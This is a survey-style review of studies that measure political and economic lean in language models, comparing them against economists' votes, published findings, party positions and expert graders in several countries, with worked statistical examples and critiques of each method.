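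Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the economics version also has a circularity, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference statements and was one of the 15 models tested. Its reasons may therefore resemble the references in style as well as in opinion. It ranked seventh on actual votes but third on inferred votes, and its inferred votes matched its actual votes more closely than any other model's did. Both results are consistent with an advantage from writing the references, but neither proves it. The other models' inferred opinions also depend on Claude's version of how an economist would argue for each answer.

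### Freshwater and saltwater economists

American economists sometimes call the market-oriented school associated with Chicago "freshwater" and the more interventionist school of coastal universities "saltwater". Gürdal and Torul counted panel members at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They measured how much more often each model's vote matched the votes of each group's members than those of other economists on the same proposition.

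The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, for the leading model from each company. The last column gives a 95% margin for the difference, calculated from the two published standard errors as if the estimates were independent. If the errors are positively correlated, the true margins are narrower.

| Model | Saltwater | Freshwater | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.89 | 1.80 | −0.09 | ±1.7 |
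| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.78 | 1.93 | ±1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.33 | 1.61 | 0.28 | ±1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.49 | 1.77 | 1.28 | ±1.6 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 1.04 | 2.24 | 1.20 | ±1.7 |

Only Claude's difference is larger than its margin, and not by much. Gürdal and Torul report a statistically significant freshwater effect in 13 of the 15 models, but that test compares freshwater economists with unaffiliated ones. Saltwater economists also matched most of the models more often than unaffiliated economists did. The freshwater figure was higher than the saltwater figure in 10 of the 15 models. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin give at least ten heads about 15% of the time, and a lopsided count is even more likely here because the models are similar.

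Even a real difference need not be ideological. The regressions use all 45,983 responses, including those in which an economist gave no opinion. If those responses count as mismatches, economists who abstain less will match the models more often, whatever their views. An economist's workplace is also an uncertain guide to their views. Gordon and Dahl found no tendency for panel members from the same department to agree, although Van Gunten and colleagues later found an ideological dimension related to department and party. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched American panel members 3.2 points more often than European ones, a larger gap than between freshwater and saltwater economists.

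The results of *Silicon Experts* show a freshwater tilt in the models' votes and a saltwater tilt in their written reasons, although the abstract places the freshwater bias in their reasoning. To measure the tilt in the reasons, Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulate the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of Hoover. The average position of the 15 models was 1.10 units from the simulated Acemoglu, 1.12 from the simulated Saez and 1.16 from the simulated Cochrane. On the 346 propositions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two points apart, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu.

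This result depends on inferred votes of doubtful accuracy and on one model's simulation of three people. It also lacks a baseline. If the panel's most common answers are also closer to the simulated Acemoglu, the models may only be agreeing with the panel. The dataset contains real votes by economists at MIT, Berkeley and Hoover, which would be a better standard than simulated ones. The votes show a possible freshwater tilt in one model, and the evidence for a saltwater tilt in the reasons is weak.

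### Published findings as the standard

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared models with published research instead of economists' opinions. It used the benchmark from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, the setting and the direction of the effect (positive, negative, mixed or not significant). For example, one finding covers how a higher subsidy affected the take-up of insurance in an experiment in China's Jiangxi province.

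A language model extracted the findings in three separate runs, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least two. Three other models then scored the quality of these findings, and this filter removed 27.3% of them. Three economics professors, two of them authors of the paper, checked a sample of 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter.

For the study of ideology, a language model labelled the direction of effect that a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, such as those on how a higher minimum wage affects employment. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these contested findings, the market expectation in 371, and neither in the remaining 178. Twenty models then predicted the direction of each effect from the setting,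 cause and outcome.

All but three of the models were more accurate when the published result suited interventionists. The table gives the averages, the widest gap and the three exceptions, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Models | Accurate when the result suits interventionists | Accurate when it suits the market side | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 |
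| 7 open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

With this number of findings, chance could give a single model a gap of about six points in either direction. Sixteen models had larger gaps, all on the interventionist side. The gaps in the other four, including the three exceptions, could be due to chance. The models' wrong answers were less uniform in direction, leaning towards the market side in five models.

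To test whether market-friendly findings were harder to predict, Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty on the same subject. The models were still less accurate on the market-friendly ones. In a regression that also controlled for the model and the direction of the effect, the odds of a correct answer were about 50% higher when the finding suited interventionists. Several rewordings of the prompt did not remove the gap. However, a language model rated the difficulty, and it may share the blind spots of the models under test. A language model also labelled the ideological expectations.

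Some of the tilt seems to come from pretraining data. In two Qwen models, the gap was already 10 to 12 points before instruction tuning, and tuning widened it to 16 and 20 points. Newer models in the study tended to have smaller gaps, so the average gap may not describe current models.

### How the standard changes the verdict

A model can agree perfectly with economists and still appear biased when measured against published findings. In a hypothetical case, ten studies settle ten contested questions, five in favour of the interventionist side and five in favour of the market-friendly side. The majority of a panel of economists agrees with all five interventionist findings but only three of the market-friendly ones. A model that copies the panel has no bias relative to it, but measured against the studies, its accuracy is 40 points higher on the interventionist findings (100%) than on the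 market-friendly ones (60%).

This could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions, but no one has tested it. The studies also used different questions, sets of models and definitions of the two camps. The conflict is smaller for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model with a detectable freshwater tilt in its votes, was also one of the three exceptions among Lee and colleagues' models. GPT-5.2 showed no tilt between the two camps of economists but was 10.2 points more accurate on interventionist findings, the same combination as in the invented case. To test the explanation, researchers would need to ask economists and models the same questions, and choose ones that several good studies have already addressed.

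Neither standard is the same as the truth. One of the first statements put to the panel was that the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise economic growth by at least one percentage point in 2012. Gordon and Dahl report that 41% of members were uncertain, 37% disagreed and 17% strongly disagreed. A model scored against the modal answer, "Uncertain", would be marked wrong for answering "Disagree", even though 54% of the panel rejected the statement. The model's training data might also cover what happened in 2012, which the members did not know when they answered.

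The modal answer gives specialists no more weight than other economists. Economists who reported the highest confidence gave the modal answer less often than those with moderate confidence, and some of these dissenters may be right. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists were more confident than other panel members but not significantly more likely to reject the consensus, so a confident dissenter is not necessarily a specialist. They also found much more agreement on questions with a large research literature, where the modal answer is better evidence of the truth.

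A published finding is only one study's estimate for one time and place. *EconCausal* matched 415 pairs of studies on comparable questions and found that 30% of the pairs reported different results. Journals may also prefer some results to others, which would distort the standard used to judge models. Models did worst on findings of no significant effect, predicting only 19% of them correctly. This is a serious weakness on subjects such as the minimum wage, where one of the main positions is that the effect on jobs is close to zero.

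Economists do not reliably predict individual findings either. Three economists answered a small set of the benchmark's questions and were right on 35.6% of those about economics, while the closed models averaged 55.8%. Each economist answered only ten questions on this task, some of them outside their own field, so the result cannot be used to rank economists against models. It does suggest that an expert's opinion can often differ from a study's result.

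Researchers can also look for a lean without using either standard. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o mini to act as a minister or central banker and score policies from 0 to 100, given forecasts of their effects. High unemployment lowered the score by 16 points, and environmental harm and inequality each lowered it by 14. High inflation lowered it by only 7, and high growth raised it by 3. Four other models also gave unemployment the most weight when they scored a fiscal stimulus.

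Chupilkin describes these priorities as left of centre, but the weights depend on how much the forecasts varied. The high and low growth forecasts differed by 1.5 percentage points, and a larger difference might have given growth more weight. No economists scored the same policies, so the experiment cannot show whether the models' priorities differ from theirs.

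## Models placed among political parties

Panels of economists can't show where a model stands on crime, immigration or schools, so researchers who want to cover all of politics often compare models with political parties. They look up how each party voted on a proposal or answered a questionnaire, put the same items to a model and see which parties it resembles. Political scientists also rate parties on standard scales, and researchers use these ratings to map the parties' positions. Most such studies place models at or to the left of the centre of a country's party system. However, a model can land in the centre of a party map for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with balanced answers.

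### The Chapel Hill Expert Survey

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which began in 1999, is the longest-running source of expert ratings in Europe. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 wave, in which 609 political scientists who specialise in political parties and European integration rated 279 parties in 31 countries, with about 20 experts per country.

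Experts rate the party leaderships in the country they study on scales from 0 to 10. On the economic scale, a party near 0 wants the government to redistribute wealth and regulate business, while a party near 10 wants low taxes, privatisation and light regulation. The cultural scale runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist" and covers matters such as immigration and civil liberties. A party's score is the average of the experts' ratings, so ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5 give a score of 4. Averaging evens out individual experts' mistakes but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

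The survey needs separate scales for economics and culture because some parties are left-wing on one and right-wing on the other. Germany's Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, for instance, combines far-left economics with far-right positions on culture. A single scale that averaged the two would put it near the centre, although its policies are not centrist.

### Voting on real motions

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used the survey to place models among the parties of the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. They did this in five steps:

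1. They collected motions on which each parliament had voted, along with every party's vote.
2. They kept only the clauses that call for action, because the preambles often argue for the motion.
3. They told each model to vote "for" or "against" every motion (or to abstain, in the Spanish test) and gave it no other information.
4. They counted how often each model voted the same way as each party.
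5. They fitted a statistical link between the parties' votes and their Chapel Hill scores, then used it to turn each model's votes into a position on both scales.

| Parliament | Motions | Parties | Nearest to the models on the map | Least agreement with the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 (2022–2024) | 15 | Progressive and centre-left parties on economics, moderate or mildly traditional ones on culture | PVV, Forum for Democracy |
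| Norway | 10,584 (2018–2024) | 9 | Labour, Socialist Left, Red, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | 2,480 (2016–2025) | 10 | Socialists, and the Catalan parties ERC and Junts | People's Party, Vox |

The link in the last step comes from a method called partial least squares, which gives most weight to the motions that best separate parties with different expert scores. In its simplest form, the weight of a motion is

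*w* = sum over all parties of *v* × (*y* − average *y*)

where *y* is a party's expert score and *v* is its vote (+1 or −1) minus the average vote on that motion. Multiplying a model's votes, adjusted in the same way, by the weights and adding up the results gives a total, *t*. The model's position is then the average party score plus *b* × *t*, where *b* is the number that best fits the parties.

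In an invented case, four parties have economic scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and vote on three motions.

| Motion | Party at 2 | Party at 4 | Party at 6 | Party at 8 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −8 |
| Cut business tax | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +8 |
| Rename a bridge | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The fitted link puts the two left-wing parties at 3 and the two right-wing parties at 7. A model that votes for the higher minimum wage and against the tax cut is also at 3. A model that votes for every motion is at exactly 5, the centre, and so is one that votes against every motion. A model that tossed a coin on each motion would have an average position of 5 as well.

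To check the link between parties' votes and their expert scores, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time, fitted the link to the others and predicted the missing party's position. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert scores. This is good evidence that the link works for parties, but weaker evidence that it works for models. A missing party usually has an ally in the remaining data that votes much as it does, while a model may combine votes in a way that no party would.

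The Dutch results suggest that this problem is real. The models voted most often with parties such as the Party for the Animals and the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, which both score about 1 or 2 on the cultural scale. Yet the link put the models at about 5 or 6, near the Christian Democrats. Chen and colleagues describe the models as liberal and progressive on culture in all three countries, which fits their Dutch votes but not their place on the Dutch map. A habit of voting "for" could produce this mismatch. The study does not show where a program that always voted "for" would land, a baseline that would show how much of a model's position comes from habit.

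Party votes also reflect more than ideology. A governing party may vote against an opposition motion it agrees with to hold its coalition together, a reason that doesn't apply to a model. In the Netherlands and Norway, the parties the models agreed with most were all outside government for the whole period. Opposition status can't fully explain this agreement, though, because the models rarely agreed with Forum for Democracy, which was also in opposition.

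Rewording the voting instruction changed some of the smaller models' votes but few of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o mini's, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A bigger limitation is that every model in the study is old or small. Most of the open models have seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting questionnaire that records parties' official positions, and found that models with more parameters leaned further left. The parliamentary benchmark may therefore understate how far left larger models lean.

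### Attaching a party's name to a motion

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model's support for a motion depends on which party is said to have proposed it. They left the motion's text unchanged and attributed it to each party in the parliament in turn. Each party's index is the percentage of motions that a model supports when they are attributed to that party, minus the percentage it supports when no party is named. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 48 when they are attributed to a party, the index for that party is −12.

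Names of right-wing parties lowered support most consistently. In most models the index was negative for the Dutch PVV and Forum for Democracy, the Norwegian Conservatives and Progress Party, and the Spanish People's Party and Vox. GPT-4o mini's support fell strongly for right-wing parties in all three countries. Increases in support were generally smaller and followed ideology less closely. For example, Llama 2's support rose for Dutch left-wing parties but also for BBB, a populist farmers' party.

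This is stronger evidence of partisanship than the map because only the party's name changes. But an index below zero doesn't always mean bias against a particular party. Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions when almost any Norwegian party's name appeared, and DeepSeek 7B did the same with Spanish parties. These models may have reacted to having a party label at all rather than to the specific party. Comparing a left-wing and a right-wing name on the same motion is therefore more informative. Even then, a model may use the name to infer how the party would carry out a vaguely worded proposal, as a human legislator might.

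### Denmark and Sweden

Voting advice questionnaires, which are popular in countries with many parties, provide another set of party positions. Voters answer policy questions and see which parties or candidates agree with them. Two studies in 2026 used these questionnaires to test models in neighbouring countries, and their headlines seem to conflict.

The Danish study is a research brief, *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?*, by Stephanie Brandl, Mathias Wessel Tromborg and Frederik Hjorth. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) summarises it. In February and March 2026, the researchers gave models from several families, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, the statements that Danish candidates had answered before the 2022 and 2026 elections. All the models' answers were at the centre or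 to its left, close to those of the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

In a second experiment, the models recommended parties to fictitious voters whose opinions came from real candidates' answers. They recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. This is a bias against particular parties, but the favoured ones range from far left to economic right, so it is not simply a left lean. A model could also make skewed recommendations because it knows little about the smaller differences between Danish parties.

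Biased advice can still help some voters. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to recommend parties to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy views. For most respondents, following the advice would have meant choosing a party closer to their own views, and the benefit was larger for people with little formal education or interest in politics. However, the recommendations were biased in ways that Atkinson and Saproza found extremely hard to trace.

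*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench's method for Sweden. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 of IssueBench's writing tasks and its three framings, which made 24,717 Swedish prompts for each of six models (148,302 in total). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones. Each response to a neutral request received a score from −2 (wholly against the proposal) to 2 (wholly in favour), and a model's average score on a proposal was taken as its position.

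Voting questionnaires gave the positions of all eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals, scored only as −2, −1, 1 or 2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was almost equally close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented Grok as the exception.

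The published distances give a slightly different result when averaged over the three most left-wing parties (Left, Greens and Social Democrats) and the three most right-wing (Moderates, Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats).

| Model | Distance from left-wing parties | Distance from right-wing parties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.56 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 1.55 | 1.71 | 0.16 |
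| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.70 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.59 | 1.69 | 0.10 |
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.71 | 1.58 | −0.13 |

On this measure, Grok is about as far to the right as Claude is to the left, and only GPT is in the middle. The gaps are small on a scale where the distance can reach 4, and some may be due to chance. But if Grok's gap is large enough to count as a departure from the middle, so are those of DeepSeek and Mistral, which are slightly larger.

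Two features of the method also draw models towards the middle. The first is that a model can score 0 on a proposal but a party can't. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would be one point away from a party that agreed or disagreed mildly, and two points away from one that did so strongly. Its nearest party would be the one with the fewest strong answers, whatever that party's politics. GPT comes close to this case, since it mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

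The other is a tendency to support whatever is proposed. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal when the request was neutral, perhaps because some of the "neutral" requests were leading, such as one for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Excluding Grok, the models averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. A model that supports every proposal ends up in the middle when the proposals come from both sides.

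The Danish and Swedish placements are therefore more alike than the studies' headline findings. Both studies found models near the centre and close to the Social Democrats. The Danish researchers counted a position left of centre as bias and also cited the lopsided recommendations as evidence. Bruinsma and colleagues did not ask for recommendations and looked for a statistically clear preference for one party. Their failure to find one does not show that the models have no lean, especially when neighbouring parties hold similar positions.

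*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) found a clearer pattern in Germany than the one in Sweden. Before the 2025 federal election, it compared direct answers from ChatGPT 4o and two DeepSeek models with the parties' own positions. Average agreement was highest with the Greens, at 79.3%, followed by the Social Democrats and the Left Party at about 76%. The difference from Sweden could come from the models, the parties or the format, since direct answers favour a side more often than essays do.

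### Models in place of political experts

If models contain enough information about politics, researchers might use them to rate parties and institutions instead of surveying experts. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, tried this to find out whether the mass layoffs in the US government in early 2025 had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation. Experts surveyed afterwards would already know which agencies had lost staff, and this could influence their ratings. Using models released before the layoffs avoids this problem.

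Wu took 123 federal agencies and asked three open models which agency in each pair people perceive as more liberal. There were 7,503 pairs, and each model judged every pair three times. A standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry, turned the results into a score for each agency, where

log(probability that A beats B / probability that B beats A) = score of A − score of B

When two scores differ by 1.1, the higher-scoring agency wins about 75% of the time. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. They also predicted which agencies had layoffs, even after Wu controlled for budget and staff numbers.

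The models clearly reproduced most of the executives' ranking, but they may have partly memorized it, because researchers published the survey scores in 2018, well before the models' release. The result also provides almost no evidence about bias. Correlation doesn't change when every agency shifts by the same amount, so a model that rated the whole government as more liberal than the executives did could still score 0.90. Pairwise comparisons can't detect such a shift either, because they show only which agency is more liberal, not whether either is liberal.

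A model can also rank parties well but place them poorly on an absolute scale. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised ten issues, and checked the answers against coded manifestos. When the models had to pick which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the same party. When they had to assign a single party to one of four levels of emphasis, they were right only 22.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for always giving the same level. Accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt included the correct levels, so the models could use the scale but lacked the correct values.

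Models may be better at identifying where parties stand than at estimating how much emphasis parties give each subject in their writing. Attia and Chudziak cite earlier work in which models' placements of parties closely tracked expert surveys, and other work in which models rated extreme parties as more moderate than human coders did.

Wu recommends using models only where there is a good theoretical reason to measure something and an expert survey is no longer possible. Even then, there may be nothing to check a new measure against. Llama 3.3, one of the three models, also rated agencies as "knowledge institutions", and these ratings predicted layoffs too, but no expert ratings of the same quality exist. For party positions, Rovny and colleagues note that researchers still validate models' estimates against the Chapel Hill scores, so models can't yet replace the survey.

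### Why the centre is not the same as neutral

The centre of a party map differs between countries. Röttger and colleagues found that models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in the United States, while Bruinsma and colleagues, using a similar method, found them near the middle in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest this is partly because Swedish politics is further left on issues such as taxation and welfare. If so, the same essay in favour of public healthcare could count as left-wing in the United States and centrist in Sweden.

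Experts in different countries also use the left–right scale slightly differently. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (2025), de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues asked 666 experts on four continents and in Israel to rate the same descriptions of three invented parties. American experts put a party that combined welfare policies with a market economy further left than other experts did, and Danish experts put a small-government party further right. But when the researchers corrected the ratings of real parties for these differences, the new scores had a correlation of 0.992 with the originals. Differences between national centres therefore come mostly from the parties rather than from how experts use the scale.

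Elections also move the centre. Vox, now the party furthest to the right in Spain's parliament, won its first seats there in 2019, partway through the period the Spanish benchmark covers. When a party like this enters parliament, the average of all parties shifts to the right, so a model whose answers stayed the same would appear further left.

Even within one parliament, the centre depends on how the parties are weighted. Suppose four parties stand at 2, 3, 4 and 8 on the economic scale and win 10%, 10%, 25% and 55% of the vote. Their simple average is 4.25, while their average weighted by votes is 5.9. A model at 5, the midpoint of the 0–10 scale, is to the right of the simple average and to the left of the weighted one.

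A model can also be near the centre overall and still take a side on a particular issue. Sweden's Centre Party completely agrees with introducing a third legal gender and the Social Democrats completely disagree, although both are near the middle of the party system. Five of the six models tended to write in favour of the proposal, even though the Social Democrats were their nearest party overall. A user who asks one of these five models about the proposal therefore tends to get one side's case, whatever the model's average position on the 96 other issues.

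## Experts grading the answers of models and of other experts

Comparing a model with political parties shows which positions it resembles, but not whether it describes a dispute fairly. Experts can judge that by grading its answers. If they also grade answers from other experts, without knowing who wrote each one, the results can show whether the model does better than an expert. The closest examples of this blind design are studies of contract law and ethical advice, which did not score political lean.

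### Eight chatbots in 15 countries

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. They did the study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, which investigates who owns and funds the media. For each of 15 countries, they chose two sensitive topics, such as caste in India, immigration in the United Kingdom and the military dictatorship in Argentina.

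For each pair, country or topic specialists wrote or checked a one-paragraph baseline text. Experts who had not worked on the baselines asked each chatbot short, neutral questions during 2025, in English and in local languages. They used the baseline for context and scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The overall score is the average of the four.

| Dimension | What the graders looked for | Among the highest country averages | Among the lowest country averages |
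|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Descriptive wording, free of partisan or campaigning language | UK 4.69, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 3.75 |
| Tone | A restrained style suited to professional use | UK 4.56, Spain 4.38 | Argentina and Indonesia 4.00 |
| Factuality | Accurate facts, dates, people and causes | Brazil and Egypt 4.38 | Mexico, Romania and Colombia 3.75–3.81 |
| Balance | Fair inclusion of the relevant sides | Brazil 4.12, Spain 3.94 | Peru 3.38, France and India 3.50 |

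The online report gives overall averages for six of the chatbots: Grok 4.59, Gemini 4.35, ChatGPT 4.10, Perplexity 4.03, DeepSeek 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63. Grok and Gemini tended to give more detail and more recent figures on complex topics, while Meta AI and DeepSeek more often wrote short or generic paragraphs. The ranking therefore partly reflects how informative the answers were, and a chatbot with a high score could still have a political lean.

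The country averages seem to come from very few scores. Every average in the table is a rounded multiple of one-sixteenth, as it would be if each of the eight chatbots got one whole-number score on each of two topics. Changing a single score by one point would then change a country's average by about 0.06.

Dragomir and colleagues link the differences between countries to how much information about each one is easily available, especially in English. Stricter graders for some countries would produce the same pattern, and different people probably scored different countries, since the graders had regional or topic expertise. This problem affects comparisons between chatbots less, as long as the same people graded all eight on a given topic.

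The online report gives no figure for agreement between graders and does not state how many people scored each answer, so readers cannot tell how much of a half-point difference comes from the answers and how much from who graded them. Dragomir and colleagues accept that another panel might score neutrality or balance differently on subjects such as secularism and caste.

### Neutral wording with missing perspectives

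The chatbots' answers about France sounded neutral but were often incomplete. On the two French topics, secularism and political extremism, they scored well on neutrality and tone but averaged only 3.50 on balance. The chatbots often described *laïcité*, the French form of secularism, as a constitutional principle and mentioned debates about headscarves, but they frequently left out the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools, the 2010 ban on face coverings, the 2021 "separatism" law and the main court decisions.

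An answer can be neutral without being balanced, because neutrality concerns the words it uses, while balance also depends on the arguments it leaves out. For example, a sentence about "tensions" over religious symbols contains no loaded words, but it omits both the argument of a Muslim pupil who objects to the 2004 law and that of a teacher who supports it.

The overall score can hide such a gap. An answer that gets 5 each for neutrality, tone and factuality but 1 for balance still averages 4, close to the overall averages of ChatGPT and Perplexity.

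A low balance score also doesn't show which way an answer leans. On French extremism, several chatbots concentrated on the far right and gave less attention to the far left, Islamist networks and state overreach. A conservative might object to the neglect of the first two topics, and a civil liberties campaigner to the neglect of the third. To measure lean, graders would need to record whose case is missing from each answer, then check whether the omissions mostly hurt the same side.

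Vagueness can also make an answer sound neutral. When asked about Egypt's elections, several chatbots described tightly controlled voting and a dominant presidency, but some explained less clearly than others how the authorities keep elections uncompetitive, for instance by disqualifying candidates or imprisoning challengers. The experts' baseline texts emphasized these methods. Answers about Egypt still had one of the highest average ratings for factuality, since a general statement can be accurate but not very informative.

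### Limits of the 15-country study

Dragomir and colleagues report no scores for human writing, so their results cannot support their conclusion that free chatbots already provide information that is "more neutral" than many human-authored sources. Some graders scored the experts' baseline texts to calibrate their judgements, but the analysis leaves those scores out. Publishing them would not give a fair comparison either, because the graders knew which text was the experts' and had used it as a guide.

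The researchers picked topics to match the Media and Journalism Research Center's focus on media, governance and human rights, so the averages do not describe political questions in general. One Indonesian topic is titled "Jokowi clinging to power", a description that supporters of the former president Joko Widodo would reject. According to the biographies in the centre's *Artificial Intelligence Market*, most contributors are journalists, media scholars and policy specialists. The researchers do not report the graders' political views.

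The graders probably also knew which chatbot had written each answer, because they asked the questions themselves. A grader's opinion of Elon Musk or of the Chinese government could then affect the scores of Grok or DeepSeek.

### Law professors judging their colleagues

The blind comparison by Salinas and colleagues avoids several of these problems. Its 16 professors all taught contract law in the United States from the same casebook. They submitted questions like those first-year students ask, and the researchers selected 40: ten on cases and statutes, ten on legal doctrine, ten on hypothetical disputes and ten on policy. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of NotebookLM that could consult the casebook, answered all 40.

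In the 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors had to pick one answer from each pair. When a model's answer was paired with a professor's, they chose the model's about 75% of the time. All 16 judges preferred the models' answers overall, although one chose them only 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers beat the models' between 3% and 51% of the time, so the best-performing professor roughly matched the models.

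Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

The conditions may have favoured the models, because Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. These limits are realistic for a conversation after class, but they do not show what professors can write with more time and access to sources. Removing the few answers that professors had researched, or that were on subjects unfamiliar to them, barely changed the results.

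Length was the strongest predictor of which answer the judges chose, even though the researchers told the models to aim for 50 to 108 words, the range that covered the middle half of the professors' sample answers. When the other measured features were equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. The models still won more often than length and style predicted, which suggests that the judges also preferred the content of the models' answers.

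Salinas and colleagues also report that two judges of the same pair of answers agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypothetical disputes. They take this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because the rates are higher than the minimum possible given how often the models won. But agreement can never fall below that minimum, so exceeding it is weak evidence.

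The agreement expected by chance is a better baseline. Two judges who independently pick Gemini's answer 76% of the time each will agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement is barely above that on doctrine and hypothetical disputes, and clearly above it on policy.

The judges were also volunteers. Salinas and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from the casebook, and the 16 who took part were more likely than the rest to work at a top-ranked law school. An automated judge later ranked newer models above the professors too, so the result does not depend on the two Google models.

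This study of contract law teaching measures the quality of answers, not their political lean. Even its policy questions are mostly about the reasons for existing rules, such as why courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract, so a left-wing and a right-wing professor could give the same good answer. The result is evidence that a model can explain a disputed rule well to a student, but it does not show how the model would handle abortion or immigration.

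### A model and a newspaper ethicist

Moral advice is closer to political disputes over values. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas, and that they rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

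The raters did not know the source of the advice, but they were lay people recruited online, so their ratings measure what the public thinks of the advice, not whether specialists think it is sound. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long and serious thought. This is a strong objection to using the ratings as evidence of moral expertise, but it matters less if the question is only whether people find the advice trustworthy.

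Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 of Appiah's columns published after the model's release. The researchers also showed GPT-4 one of his replies so that its advice would be similar in style.

The expert graders in that study's pilot were academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Eleven of them chose between the two pieces of advice without knowing the source, and they picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. With so few experts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so the result is consistent with a clear preference for either source. Lay participants picked GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, a statistically significant preference.

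In the main experiment, lay participants said whether they would want advice from a human expert or an AI. Some answered before seeing any advice, and others after reading both pieces. Reading the advice usually made people more favourable to GPT-4, but it made them less favourable on four dilemmas, including one about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. On these four, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. In a political test, an abstract answer might score as neutral only because it takes no position.

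### Designing a blind test of political lean

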